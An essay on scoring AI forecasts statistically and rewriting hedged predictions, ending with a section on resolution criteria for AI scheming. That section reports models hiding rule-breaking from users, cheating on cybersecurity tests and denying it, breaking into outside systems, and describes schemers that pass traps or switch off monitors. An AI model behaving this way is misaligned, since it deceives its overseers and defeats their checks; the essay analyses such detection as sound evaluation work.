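The third question resolved "no". The forecaster had given that outcome a 60 percent chance and the skeptic had given it 30, so the skeptic lost half the money. Shafer suggests that multiplying the stake by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. With five hits out of six, this skeptic has multiplied the stake by slightly less than 5.

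A large profit counts against the forecaster because it would be unlikely if the forecaster were right. Every bet would then be fair, so the skeptic's money would stay at $1 on average. Suppose the skeptic stops on reaching $20. The chance of getting there would be at most 1/20, because a higher chance would push the average above 20 × 1/20 = $1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved this in 1939. For the skeptic with $4.54, the chance of reaching that amount would be at most 1/4.54, or 22 percent.

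Ville's limit covers the whole run of bets, so the skeptic may check the total after every question and decide whether to continue. With an ordinary significance test, stopping as soon as the result looks good makes false alarms much more common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56 percent of whom admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. Anyone who follows AI forecasts will be tempted to do the same, because the questions resolve at irregular times and the running score is easy to see.

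The skeptic can also work out beforehand whether a list of questions is worth using. Shafer's *implied target* is the betting score a skeptic can roughly hope for if the skeptic's own probabilities are right. If the forecaster gives 50% on each of twenty independent questions and the skeptic gives 60%, the target is only e^(20 × 0.0201), or about 1.5, so the questions would be nearly useless however well written. If the skeptic gives 80% instead, the target is about 47.

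When a skeptic loses money betting against a forecaster, the loss is evidence against the skeptic's probabilities, but it doesn't show that the forecaster is right. Another skeptic with different probabilities might still win. For example, a forecaster who says 50 percent could beat a skeptic who says 80 percent and still be wrong if the true probability is 40 percent.

### When a hundred questions are worth ten

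Multiplying a skeptic's betting scores is valid only if each bet is fair given everything that has already happened. Forecasters meet this condition if they update their forecasts as earlier questions resolve and their probabilities are right, but not if they publish a hundred forecasts of 50 percent on January 1 and never revise them.

A list of a hundred 50 percent forecasts doesn't specify how the events depend on each other. They might all depend on a single coin toss, with heads producing the outcomes later observed and tails producing the opposite of each. Each event would then have a 50 percent chance, and so would the whole observed pattern. The same explanation is available whatever happens, so unless the forecaster commits to something more, the hundred forecasts together can count at most 2 to 1 against them, the same as a single forecast. Ramdas and colleagues explain that a tester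 who doesn't know how the outcomes depend on each other can safely average the betting scores but not multiply them, and if no score can exceed 2, the average can't either.

Real events are rarely tied together so tightly, but a weak connection is enough to do a lot of damage. Let r be the correlation between any two outcomes on the list, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always turn out the same way. The share of events that happen then varies as much as it would with only

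n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| Questions on the list | Worth at r = 0.02 | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 33.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 47.7 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 50 | 10 | 3.3 |

If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.1, even the longest possible list is equivalent to only ten independent questions. That correlation is small. Two fifty percent events with it turn out the same way 55 percent of the time instead of 50. But ten questions are too few, since separating 50 from 60 percent takes 147 independent questions and separating 50 from 80 takes at least 13. To get the equivalent of 147, a tester would need a correlation below 0.007. The formula is exact for averages such as a hit rate and only a rough guide for likelihood ratios. *When More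 Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks, where the same limit holds when a tester draws more answers from a model to estimate its average score.

Questions about AI are especially prone to this problem because benchmark scores, release dates, company revenues and the share of code that AI writes all depend on the general pace of progress. A new training method could push dozens of questions toward yes in the same year, and a chip shortage or an agreed pause could push them toward no.

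For example, suppose next year is equally likely to be fast or slow for AI, and each of twenty milestones has a 75 percent chance of happening in a fast year and a 25 percent chance in a slow one. A forecaster who knows this, but not which kind of year it will be, correctly gives each milestone a 50 percent chance. About fifteen milestones will happen in a fast year and about five in a slow one. Exactly ten will happen only about 1 percent of the time. Suppose a tester wrongly treats the milestones as independent and rejects the forecaster if at least fifteen or at most five happen. The tester expects to reject a correct forecaster 4 percent of the time, but will do so 62 percent of the time. The correlation between any two milestones is 0.25, so the twenty questions are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and no list of such milestones for that year, however long, could be worth more than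 four.

The same correlation can reward gambling. A forecaster who assumes a fast year and says 75 percent to every question can expect an average Brier score of 0.19 if the guess is right and 0.44 if it is wrong. The gamble scores worse on average than the honest forecaster's 0.25, but it beats the honest forecaster half the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this danger for AI systems that forecast politics. In September 2024, many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A system that treated one result as certain had a better chance of topping the ranking than one that weighed both. The winner is more likely to have gambled when more systems enter.

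Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasting dates each time, so that one election affects only one period. In the example of fast and slow years, four yearly lists would count as up to sixteen independent questions if the pace in one year did not help predict the pace in the next. That is about enough to distinguish 50 percent from 80 percent. But a fast year for AI probably makes another fast year more likely, so the lists would count as fewer than sixteen.

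The forecaster can also update during the year. After seeing the first five milestones happen, someone who understands the example would raise the probability of each of the remaining fifteen from 50 to almost 75 percent. The skeptic would then have to bet at the new odds, and could multiply the scores without assuming that the milestones are independent. But updating doesn't add information, and if the dispute is about the pace of AI progress itself, most further questions about the same year only measure that pace again.

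### Passing a test without knowing anything

Even with plenty of questions, a forecaster's record may be weak evidence of what the forecaster knows. Negating statements at random works only for forecasters who word their own lists, but mathematicians have shown that a similar trick can work when somebody else writes the questions.

*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) recounts Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's 1998 proof that a person who knows nothing about a sequence of events can become calibrated in the long run, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts at random. One way to do this is to use only round numbers and keep a separate record for each. Suppose that more than half of the events labeled 50 percent have happened, but fewer than 60 percent of those labeled 60. The label 50 now needs more failures and the label 60 needs more successes. The forecaster picks between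 the two labels with a weighted coin. If the next event happens, it improves the record at 60 or worsens the record at 50, depending on which label was picked. If it doesn't happen, it worsens the record at 60 or improves the record at 50. With the right weights, the expected improvement and damage nearly cancel in both cases, so the errors shrink as a share of the growing record.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result beyond calibration in 2003. As Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) summarize it in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, if a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass a test, then a completely ignorant one can also find forecasts that are likely to pass, regardless of what happens. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to reveal the true probabilities first, the forecaster could copy them and would probably pass, because the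 test is designed to pass true experts. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games, shows that a player who may randomize can do as well without seeing the opponent's choice first. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that is likely to pass whatever nature does.

Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, gives a simple example of a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass. The forecaster passes if they gave the observed answers a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did (a likelihood ratio above 1). Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions and the benchmark is 50 percent for each, which gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences of answers a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others 1/1,023. This beats the benchmark on every sequence except the one ruled out, so the forecaster passes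 with a probability of 99.9 percent.

The forecaster wins that test by a ratio of only 1.001 to 1, so requiring 20 to 1 would defeat the trick. By Ville's argument, if the benchmark is right, a forecaster has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching 20 to 1 against it, even by randomizing. But a true expert who agrees with the benchmark would also fail the stricter test. For most purposes this matters little, because such an expert adds nothing to what people already know.

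Manipulation matters most when someone pays for forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni imagine a tester who offers a reward for a forecast and charges a larger penalty if it fails the test. With a reward of $1, a penalty of $10 and a 5 percent chance that a true expert fails, an expert expects to gain 50 cents. The penalty is meant to keep ignorant people away, but if they can manipulate the test so that they too fail only 5 percent of the time, they expect the same gain and will also sign up.

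These results rest on strong assumptions. The forecaster knows the test in advance and may randomize, and events do not react to the random choices. The test must also pass an expert who reports the true probabilities, whatever they are. The results cover only tests that reach a verdict after a limited number of outcomes, or that use only the forecasts made along the way. Olszewski and Sandroni built a test that avoids these results by also examining what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. They claim only that an ignorant forecaster can fail it, not that failure is likely.

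Pomatto drops the assumption that the forecaster may submit any theory. If everyone agrees, for instance, that the events behave like tosses of one coin with an unknown bias, the forecaster must name a bias and can't submit the strange theory that rules out one sequence. More generally, testing works if an observer who spreads their belief widely over the permitted theories ends up with forecasts far from those of every permitted theory. The best test then uses a likelihood ratio to compare the forecaster with that observer. But people who disagree about AI takeoff seldom share even a rough model of how the events arise.

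### Comparing two forecasters

A tester can avoid much of the difficulty by comparing two forecasters on the same questions. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) showed that if one forecaster knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that forecaster within a fixed time, even if the tester knows nothing about those probabilities beforehand. The ignorant forecaster has to keep up with someone who gives the right probability every time, rather than only beat a fixed rule, and Ville's limit makes it unlikely that he will ever get far ahead.

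In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) set three conditions for a fair test between two forecasters. The test must treat them alike whatever their names, neither forecaster should expect it to come out strongly for the other, and each must have a chance of winning when events they considered relatively likely occur. Essentially only the likelihood ratio meets all three conditions. Kavaler and Smorodinsky also proved that an ignorant forecaster can differ substantially from an informed one only a limited number of times before the test very probably exposes the difference. That limit depends on how much confidence the tester wants and how large a difference counts as substantial, but not on the subject being forecast.

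Comparing two forecasters can show which is better, but the better one may still be wrong. In an example from Kavaler and Smorodinsky, a fair coin decides whether it rains each day. One forecaster always gives a 60 percent chance of rain, and another always gives 10 percent. On average, it takes about six days to get 20-to-1 evidence in favor of the forecaster who says 60. Showing that 60 is too high would take the usual 147 days. A near-even forecaster on AI could likewise beat every confident rival and still be 10 percentage points off.

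Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. For example, a tester might collect all the questions to which one forecaster gave 50 percent and another gave 80. If about half of those events happen, the first forecaster passes and the second fails. If about 80 percent happen, the first fails, even if half of all the events they rated at 50 percent happened. A true expert is guaranteed to pass in the long run whatever the others forecast, but sorting the questions this way leaves fewer in each group.

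None of these comparisons can distinguish an expert from someone who copies the expert's numbers. In the contest Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed, participants submit a coded version of their forecasts before the deadline and reveal the numbers only afterward, so they can't see competitors' forecasts in time to copy them or change their own once the deadline has passed.

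## Finding the hedges in a claim and rewriting it

Comparing two forecasters requires a number from each, but many public statements about AI contain no number, or one that can be interpreted in several ways. A *hedge* is wording that lets a speaker claim to have been right whatever happens. People often hedge out of caution or habit rather than to deceive, but their statements are just as hard to test.

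Five questions bring most hedges to light:

1. What event is the speaker predicting, and who could tell whether it happened?
2. By what date?
3. With what probability?
4. On what condition, if any?
5. Which outcome would cost the speaker anything?

One way to find a hedge is to write down how the speaker would probably reply if the event happened and if it didn't. If they could defend both replies by quoting the original sentence, it contains a hedge. A 50 percent forecast with a clear event and a date is not a hedge, because its score goes on the forecaster's record whatever happens.

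### Words in place of numbers

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, cite a *Wall Street Journal* report from that January. According to the report's headline, the head of the AI company Anthropic said that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. If 2027 ends without such an AI, he can reply that he only said it could happen. (The "could" may have been the newspaper's choice.)

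Sherman Kent, a senior American intelligence analyst, discovered how little hedges convey. Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that an official estimate of March 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent had meant 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

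Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. He counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 percent of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. These are some of the analysts' answers:

| Expression | Most common answer | Answers within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
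| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

The words that people most often read as 50 percent are among those they agree on least, so speakers who think the odds are near even have the most reason to give a number.

Later studies found the same weakness. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) recounts that the statisticians Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found broad agreement on most, but not on "possible". According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret that word to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. This average combines different readings of the word. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) describes research in which some people took "possible" literally, as any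 chance at all, while others took it to mean that something rarely happens.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run some of the largest forecasting studies, makes vague language one of his main targets. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean 10 percent or 90 percent, depending on context. Tetlock's slides, *How much better can we get*, give a range of 2 to 56 percent for "it could happen" and 22 to 89 percent for "a real possibility".

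The meaning of a hedge also depends on the subject. Most people take "a good chance" of being assaulted to mean a higher probability than "a good chance" of rain, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). Readers may therefore put a higher number on "a real possibility" of AI takeover than on "a real possibility" of a late product launch.

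In a more recent example, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity could lose control over its future during 2027 (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports a quiz with more than 5,000 participants, whose answers varied more for "realistic possibility" than for any other phrase. In Britain the phrase officially means 40 to 50 percent, while Wark's respondents mostly read "unlikely" as 10 to 30 percent. Mowshowitz doesn't have to use either scale, but the two halves of his phrase suggest different probabilities.

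Kent's remedy was a table of fixed meanings, in which "chances about even" meant 50 percent, give or take 10. Colleagues he nicknamed the "poets" objected that this gave language a false precision. Kent granted them one strong point, that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. His table never became standard, but a writer can avoid the problem by printing the number beside the word.

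### What coarse categories cost

Some analysts defend vague words by saying their judgment can't support anything finer. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this defense with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics. They divided the scale into equal categories, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category, and measured how much the Brier scores worsened. The table gives the median change. Superforecasters are the top 2 percent of participants in each year of the tournament.

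| Number of categories | Comparable wording | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "we assess", "we believe" | 22% worse | 142% worse |
| 3 | low, moderate or high confidence | 7% worse | 55% worse |
| 7 | "unlikely", "even chance", "likely" and so on | 1% worse | 10% worse |

The best forecasters lost the most because their small distinctions contained real information. Their percentage losses look dramatic partly because their scores were already so good that a small change was proportionally large.

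Rounding did the least harm in the middle of the scale. Moving every forecast between 43 and 56 percent to 50 worsened scores by 1.3 percent on average, and superforecasters' scores by 1.8 percent. Near the ends of the scale, rounding worsened superforecasters' scores by 86 percent on average. Someone with a near-even view therefore needn't worry about whether to say 47 or 52 percent. The danger is in using a word that covers both 55 and 95 percent. If forecasts are rounded into only two categories, 55 percent becomes 75, which raises the expected Brier score by 0.2², or 0.04.

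Friedman and colleagues studied forecasts made an average of 76 days before the question closed. None were for events years away, so the value of fine distinctions in long-range AI forecasts is still unknown.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found, in experiments with national security professionals, that numerical estimates made people more cautious and readier to gather information. This is evidence against the worry some people have that numbers encourage rash decisions by giving guesses authority they don't deserve.

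### No date, or no fixed event

When a forecast fails, the forecaster can say that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Tetlock and colleagues call these the close-call and off-on-timing defenses. A deadline rules out the off-on-timing defense only if it is a calendar date. When Wark asked respondents what "next few years" meant, 19 percent chose two to three years, 30 percent two to four, and 34 percent two to five.

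Company leaders also often fail to define the event they describe. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that his company was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" (quoted by Kokotajlo and colleagues). He was describing a goal, so he didn't need to give a date. But anyone who treats the remark as a forecast has to decide what "the true sense" means, and Altman could later say that a disappointing system qualifies or that an impressive one doesn't.

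*AI 2027* also notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. This prediction does have a deadline, about 2030, but AGI has no agreed definition, so each company can decide for itself whether it has succeeded.

Skeptics hedge too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed various conclusions of *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Readers can't tell whether he thinks the chance of superhuman AI by 2030 is 10 percent or one in a million. He will look right if it doesn't arrive by then, and if it does, he can say he was criticizing the story's details.

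The investor Marc Andreessen puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 0 percent, according to Cosmos Institute. In principle, no forecast is riskier, but he risks nothing by making it because he has set no deadline and nobody would be left to score him if he were wrong.

### The most likely year

*AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. In November 2025, when progress seemed to be falling behind the story, *AI 2027* added a note explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's *median* is the date by which they think the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened.

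A forecast's most likely year and its median year can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the remaining 45 percent in later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that 2027 will end without AGI.

Evidence for this defense predates publication. In February 2025, two months before publication, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that his median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028. His coauthor Eli Lifland's median was 2031. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explained that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. But the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* concedes that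 the group had not reported the old medians very prominently, and many journalists took the title as a prediction.

A most likely year is nearly useless for scoring, because the forecaster may have expected the event to happen in some other year. The forecaster should instead give the chance that the event will have happened by the end of that year, and by the end of two or three later ones. In the example, those chances would be 30 percent by the end of 2027, 45 percent by the end of 2028 and 55 percent by the end of 2029. A tester can score each one when its date arrives, although the results will be closely related.

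Later changes of mind shouldn't alter the score of the April 2025 forecast. Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030 by January 2026, and in November 2026 he and his colleagues decided that AI would probably surpass the best human researchers in 2027 after all.

### Ranges and resilience

Some speakers give a range instead of a single probability. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at around 10 to 20 percent, according to Cosmos Institute, and the AI Futures Project gives a wider range of 35 to 65 percent. Unless a rule for scoring the range is set in advance, the speaker can later choose whichever end scores better. Someone who says "30 to 70 percent" can point to the 70 if the event happens and to the 30 if it doesn't, for a Brier score of 0.09 either way, and someone who says "0 to 100 percent" can get a perfect score.

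The obvious rule is to score a range at its midpoint unless the speaker names another number beforehand. Friedman and colleagues point out that if a probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, its expected value is the midpoint. Under this rule, "30 to 70 percent" scores as 50 percent.

Replacing a range with its midpoint may also lose information. When members of a team disagree, they can publish each person's number, and a tester can score them all. When the range is for a quantity, such as a speed or a date, the forecaster can state how likely the true figure is to lie inside it. For example, METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The midpoint alone would hide how uncertain METR was, but adding a probability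 to the range would make it scorable.

A range of probabilities can also show a forecast's *resilience*, which is how well it would hold up against new evidence. A 50 percent forecast for a toss of a familiar coin is resilient, but the same forecast for a match between two unknown football teams is not.

Forecasters can give a single scorable number and still report its resilience by predicting where that number will be on a later date. For example, a forecaster might say, "40 percent today, and I am 80 percent confident that I will say between 30 and 55 on July 1." A tester can check this in July, long before the event resolves, and can see over many forecasts whether the later number falls inside the range about 80 percent of the time.

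A forecast must also equal the average of the forecasts the person expects to hold later, weighted by their chances. If a forecaster at 40 percent thinks the next METR report will move them to either 60 or 30, they should give the first a chance of one in three and the second two in three, because ⅓ × 60 + ⅔ × 30 = 40. Someone who expects their forecast to be higher on average in July should raise it now.

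Words convey a forecast's resilience as poorly as they convey its probability. On August 16, 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they moved their forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent. They could tell from that figure that their model had gone wrong, but nobody can score "somewhat more confident".

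Some philosophers and statisticians object to asking for a single number. They think a person with little evidence should hold an *imprecise probability*, which is a range with no favored point inside it. For example, someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at 47 percent should be willing to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it happens for 46 cents, and to sell it for 48. A person who knows very little might sensibly refuse to pay more than 30 cents or to sell for less than 70. A range of 30 to 70 percent describes that person accurately, while any single number implies that they would accept bets they would actually refuse.

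In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Cosmos Institute argues that putting a probability on human extinction presents uncertainty as if it were risk. Kent also thought analysts sometimes had no basis for odds. In those cases he wanted them to write "possible", with no adjective, as a signal to make contingency plans.

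A range is often enough for making a decision. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 10 percent, it is worth taking at any probability from 30 to 70 percent. But a range that wide is hard to test, because almost any record of outcomes is compatible with it. A forecaster who believes in imprecise probabilities can publish the range as their opinion and add one number for scoring, which commits them only to being graded on that number.

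### One statement rewritten

In his November 2026 post, Mowshowitz disagreed with the AI Futures Project's view that a superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, would probably arrive in 2027. He put the chance at "under 50% to happen, but not so far under 50%", which doesn't specify how much he disagreed. He can point to "not so far under 50%" if an SAR arrives in 2027 and to "under 50%" if it doesn't.

The rewrite should first define the event. Lifland and colleagues define an SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Mowshowitz describes it as AI that can fully automate AI research, which is a stricter standard if people can still contribute something useful. Since he is disputing the group's forecast, the rewrite should use the group's definition. No company will face exactly that choice,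 so somebody has to judge whether the definition has been met. METR is a reasonable candidate because it has already studied the pace of research at Anthropic.

The date needs only a small change, from "in 2027" to "by December 31, 2027", because "in 2027" would literally exclude an SAR that arrived in the last weeks of 2026. METR should have some months after that deadline to rule, because a company may not announce an SAR immediately.

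The best way to get the number is to ask him. Anything from 35 to 49 percent would fit his words, and if an SAR arrives, the Brier score would be 0.42 at 35 percent and 0.26 at 49 percent. If he doesn't answer, several readers can separately write down the number they think he means, and the tester can publish the median before the outcome is known. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* applies this general approach to vague published forecasts. Suppose the answer is 40 percent.

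The AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz's sentence has no condition, although he adds elsewhere that a slowdown would lengthen the timelines. This difference could account for part of the disagreement. If, for example, he gives an SAR a 45 percent chance without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 20 percent chance, his overall number is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 10 = 38 percent. The rewrite uses the overall number because it can be scored whatever the companies do.

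With a statement of resilience added, the result might read:

> There is a 40 percent chance that by December 31, 2027, at least one company will have AI researchers that, working alone, it would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. METR will decide by June 30, 2028 whether this happened. The 40 percent figure accounts for a possible slowdown. I am 80 percent confident that on July 1, 2027, my estimate will be between 20 and 65 percent.

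Under the rewritten claim, Mowshowitz would score 0.36 if an SAR arrives and 0.16 if it doesn't. If a rival said 60 percent, the outcome would favor one forecast over the other by 1.5 to 1. That is weak evidence, but more than the original sentence could provide.

Another forecast in the same post can be rewritten the same way. Mowshowitz wrote that it would be "surprising to me but not shocking" if nobody slowed down and there was still nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028. "Surprising" might mean 5 percent or 30. A tester could offer him a ticket that pays $1 in that case and adjust the price until he is equally happy to buy or sell. If he settles on 20 cents, he gives something close to an SAR an 80 percent chance by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows down.

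If he would also give a full SAR an 80 percent chance by then, we can check the two forecasts against each other. Without a slowdown, he would put the chance of an SAR at 45 percent by the end of 2027 and 80 percent by the end of 2028. If no SAR existed by the end of 2027, the chance of one in 2028 would be (80 − 45)/(100 − 45), or about 64 percent. If that seems too high to him, he should change one of the two numbers or explain how much weaker "something close to an SAR" is than a full SAR.

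## Writing resolution criteria for scheming and deceptive alignment

Scheming would be harder to detect than superhuman research ability, which a company would soon notice in an AI's output. A scheming AI could go unnoticed for years, because scheming concerns why a system behaves well, and two systems can behave identically for different reasons. Anyone who gives scheming a 50 percent chance therefore has to specify what would count as finding it.

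### A forecast about motives

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as an AI that understands how people are training it and performs well in training so that it, or other AIs, will gain power later. He contrasts schemers with models that pursue the goal their trainers intended and with models that seek only the reward for the current task. All three kinds of model might perform equally well in training.

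Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent, a little below the near-even range, for a model that meets four conditions:

- It is coherently goal-directed, meaning that it makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives.
- It understands that it is a model in training and what the training rewards.
- It is somewhat better than human-level.
- Its developers used the standard methods of 2023, which were to train a model to predict text and then to refine it with human feedback, and they applied them to varied, lengthy, real-world tasks.

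These conditions give a defender of the estimate several ways to explain away contrary evidence. If tests of a 2028 model found no scheming, the defender could reply that the model wasn't coherently goal-directed, or that its developers had added training against scheming. Carlsmith thought that simple changes, such as training on shorter tasks, might lower the risk.

Carlsmith's estimate balances two main arguments. A very wide range of goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while far fewer would make it perform well honestly, so training might produce a schemer simply because more goals lead to scheming. But training also selects among goals. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every honest one, 100 training updates that each eliminated half the remaining goals could overcome that advantage. This selection may work against schemers, because they have to spend effort planning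 and watching for a chance to act. Carlsmith weighed these arguments by intuition, describing his estimate as "just pulling a number from my gut".

The estimate does not specify a date, a particular model or a result that would settle it. Such a result is hard to specify because the definition requires only that power be a substantial part of a model's motive, and because a schemer would pretend to be harmless on any test of its motives. Carlsmith suggests experiments that might shed light on the question. Researchers can set traps, which offer a model a fake opportunity to break the rules. They can also run honest tests, in which they openly offer it something it might want, such as computing power to use as it likes, but a patient schemer could pass both kinds of test.

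### The same evidence, two answers

Many researchers use "scheming" more broadly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), quotes a common definition: "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". This definition doesn't mention training or power. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* uses an even looser category, "scheming-lite", which includes behavior that is merely consistent with knowingly pursuing such goals.

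That essay describes a Google model that received an unexpected response from a software tool. In its written reasoning, the model recognized a clear rule and a way to obey it, but it broke the rule and concealed this from the user. The case counts as scheming-lite, and probably as scheming under the broad definition. It doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition, because nothing in it suggests that the model had performed well in training to gain power later.

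Cheating on tests likewise counts as scheming under the broad definition but not under Carlsmith's. AISI found that all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A forecaster who had given "scheming" a 95 percent chance under the broad definition would claim a success, while one who had given it 5 percent under Carlsmith's would see no reason to change that estimate, even if they agreed about everything the models did and why.

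The term "deceptive alignment" is also ambiguous. Carlsmith avoids it because people use it for several kinds of deception, including any case where an AI pretends to be better aligned with human wishes than it is. A forecast question should state the full definition and use "scheming" only as a label for it.

### What a clean test result is worth

A test that finds no scheming still provides some evidence against it, even though schemers can pass tests. Their ability to do so is the difficulty behind the AI startup Mechanize's charge that predictions of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable. The strength of the evidence depends on the test's *detection rate*, the share of schemers it catches.

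Imagine 200 models, of which 100 are schemers, so a model picked at random has a 50 percent chance of being one. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of schemers and never flags an honest model. Then 20 schemers and 100 honest models pass, so a model that passes has a 20/120 chance of being a schemer, or 17 percent. If the test catches only 20 percent of schemers, 80 schemers and 100 honest models pass, and the chance is 80/180, or 44 percent.

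Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any starting point. Let p be the probability of scheming before the test, d the detection rate and f the share of honest models that the test wrongly flags. After a clean result, the probability is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table shows the results from a starting point of 50 percent.

| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of scheming after a clean result, no false alarms | 17% | 44% |
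| Chance after a clean result, 10% false alarms | 18% | 47% |
| Chance after a flag, 10% false alarms | 89% | 67% |

Repeating a weak test helps only if each attempt has an independent chance of catching the schemer. Suppose a test catches 20 percent of schemers and never raises a false alarm. If the attempts are independent, eight clean results would lower the probability of scheming from 50 to 14 percent. But the test may catch only the one schemer in five that can't recognize tests of this kind. The other four would then pass every time, so the first clean result would lower the probability to 44 percent and further clean results wouldn't change it.

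A forecaster should also account for the detection rate, because a model can be scheming without the test showing it. Again assuming no false alarms, someone who gives scheming a 50 percent chance should forecast a 40 percent chance of a detection if the test catches 80 percent of schemers, and only 10 percent if it catches 20 percent. A skeptic who gives scheming a 5 percent chance should forecast 4 percent and 1 percent. With the weaker test, a clean result favors the skeptic by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99/0.90), while a detection favors the believer by 10 to 1.

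To measure a detection rate, researchers need models that they know to be schemers. They can train some models to scheme, which Carlsmith discusses under the name "model organisms", and count how many the test catches. Schemers made this way may be clumsier than ones that arise by accident. AISI found no sabotage when it tested whether three Anthropic models would undermine safety research, but warned that its method might miss sophisticated models that commit sabotage only when confident of success.

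Searches of past records can miss cases too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) for cases where its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The search found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts in which Anthropic later found a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious. This is a much stronger negative result, but it covers only break-ins that leave traces, so it can't rule out a schemer that is still behaving well.

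### Choices in writing the criterion

Behavior is the easiest evidence to check because outsiders can read a log of what a model did without relying on the model's own account. But the same action can have different motives. A model that switches off a monitor may be seeking power, or it may be removing something that blocked its task.

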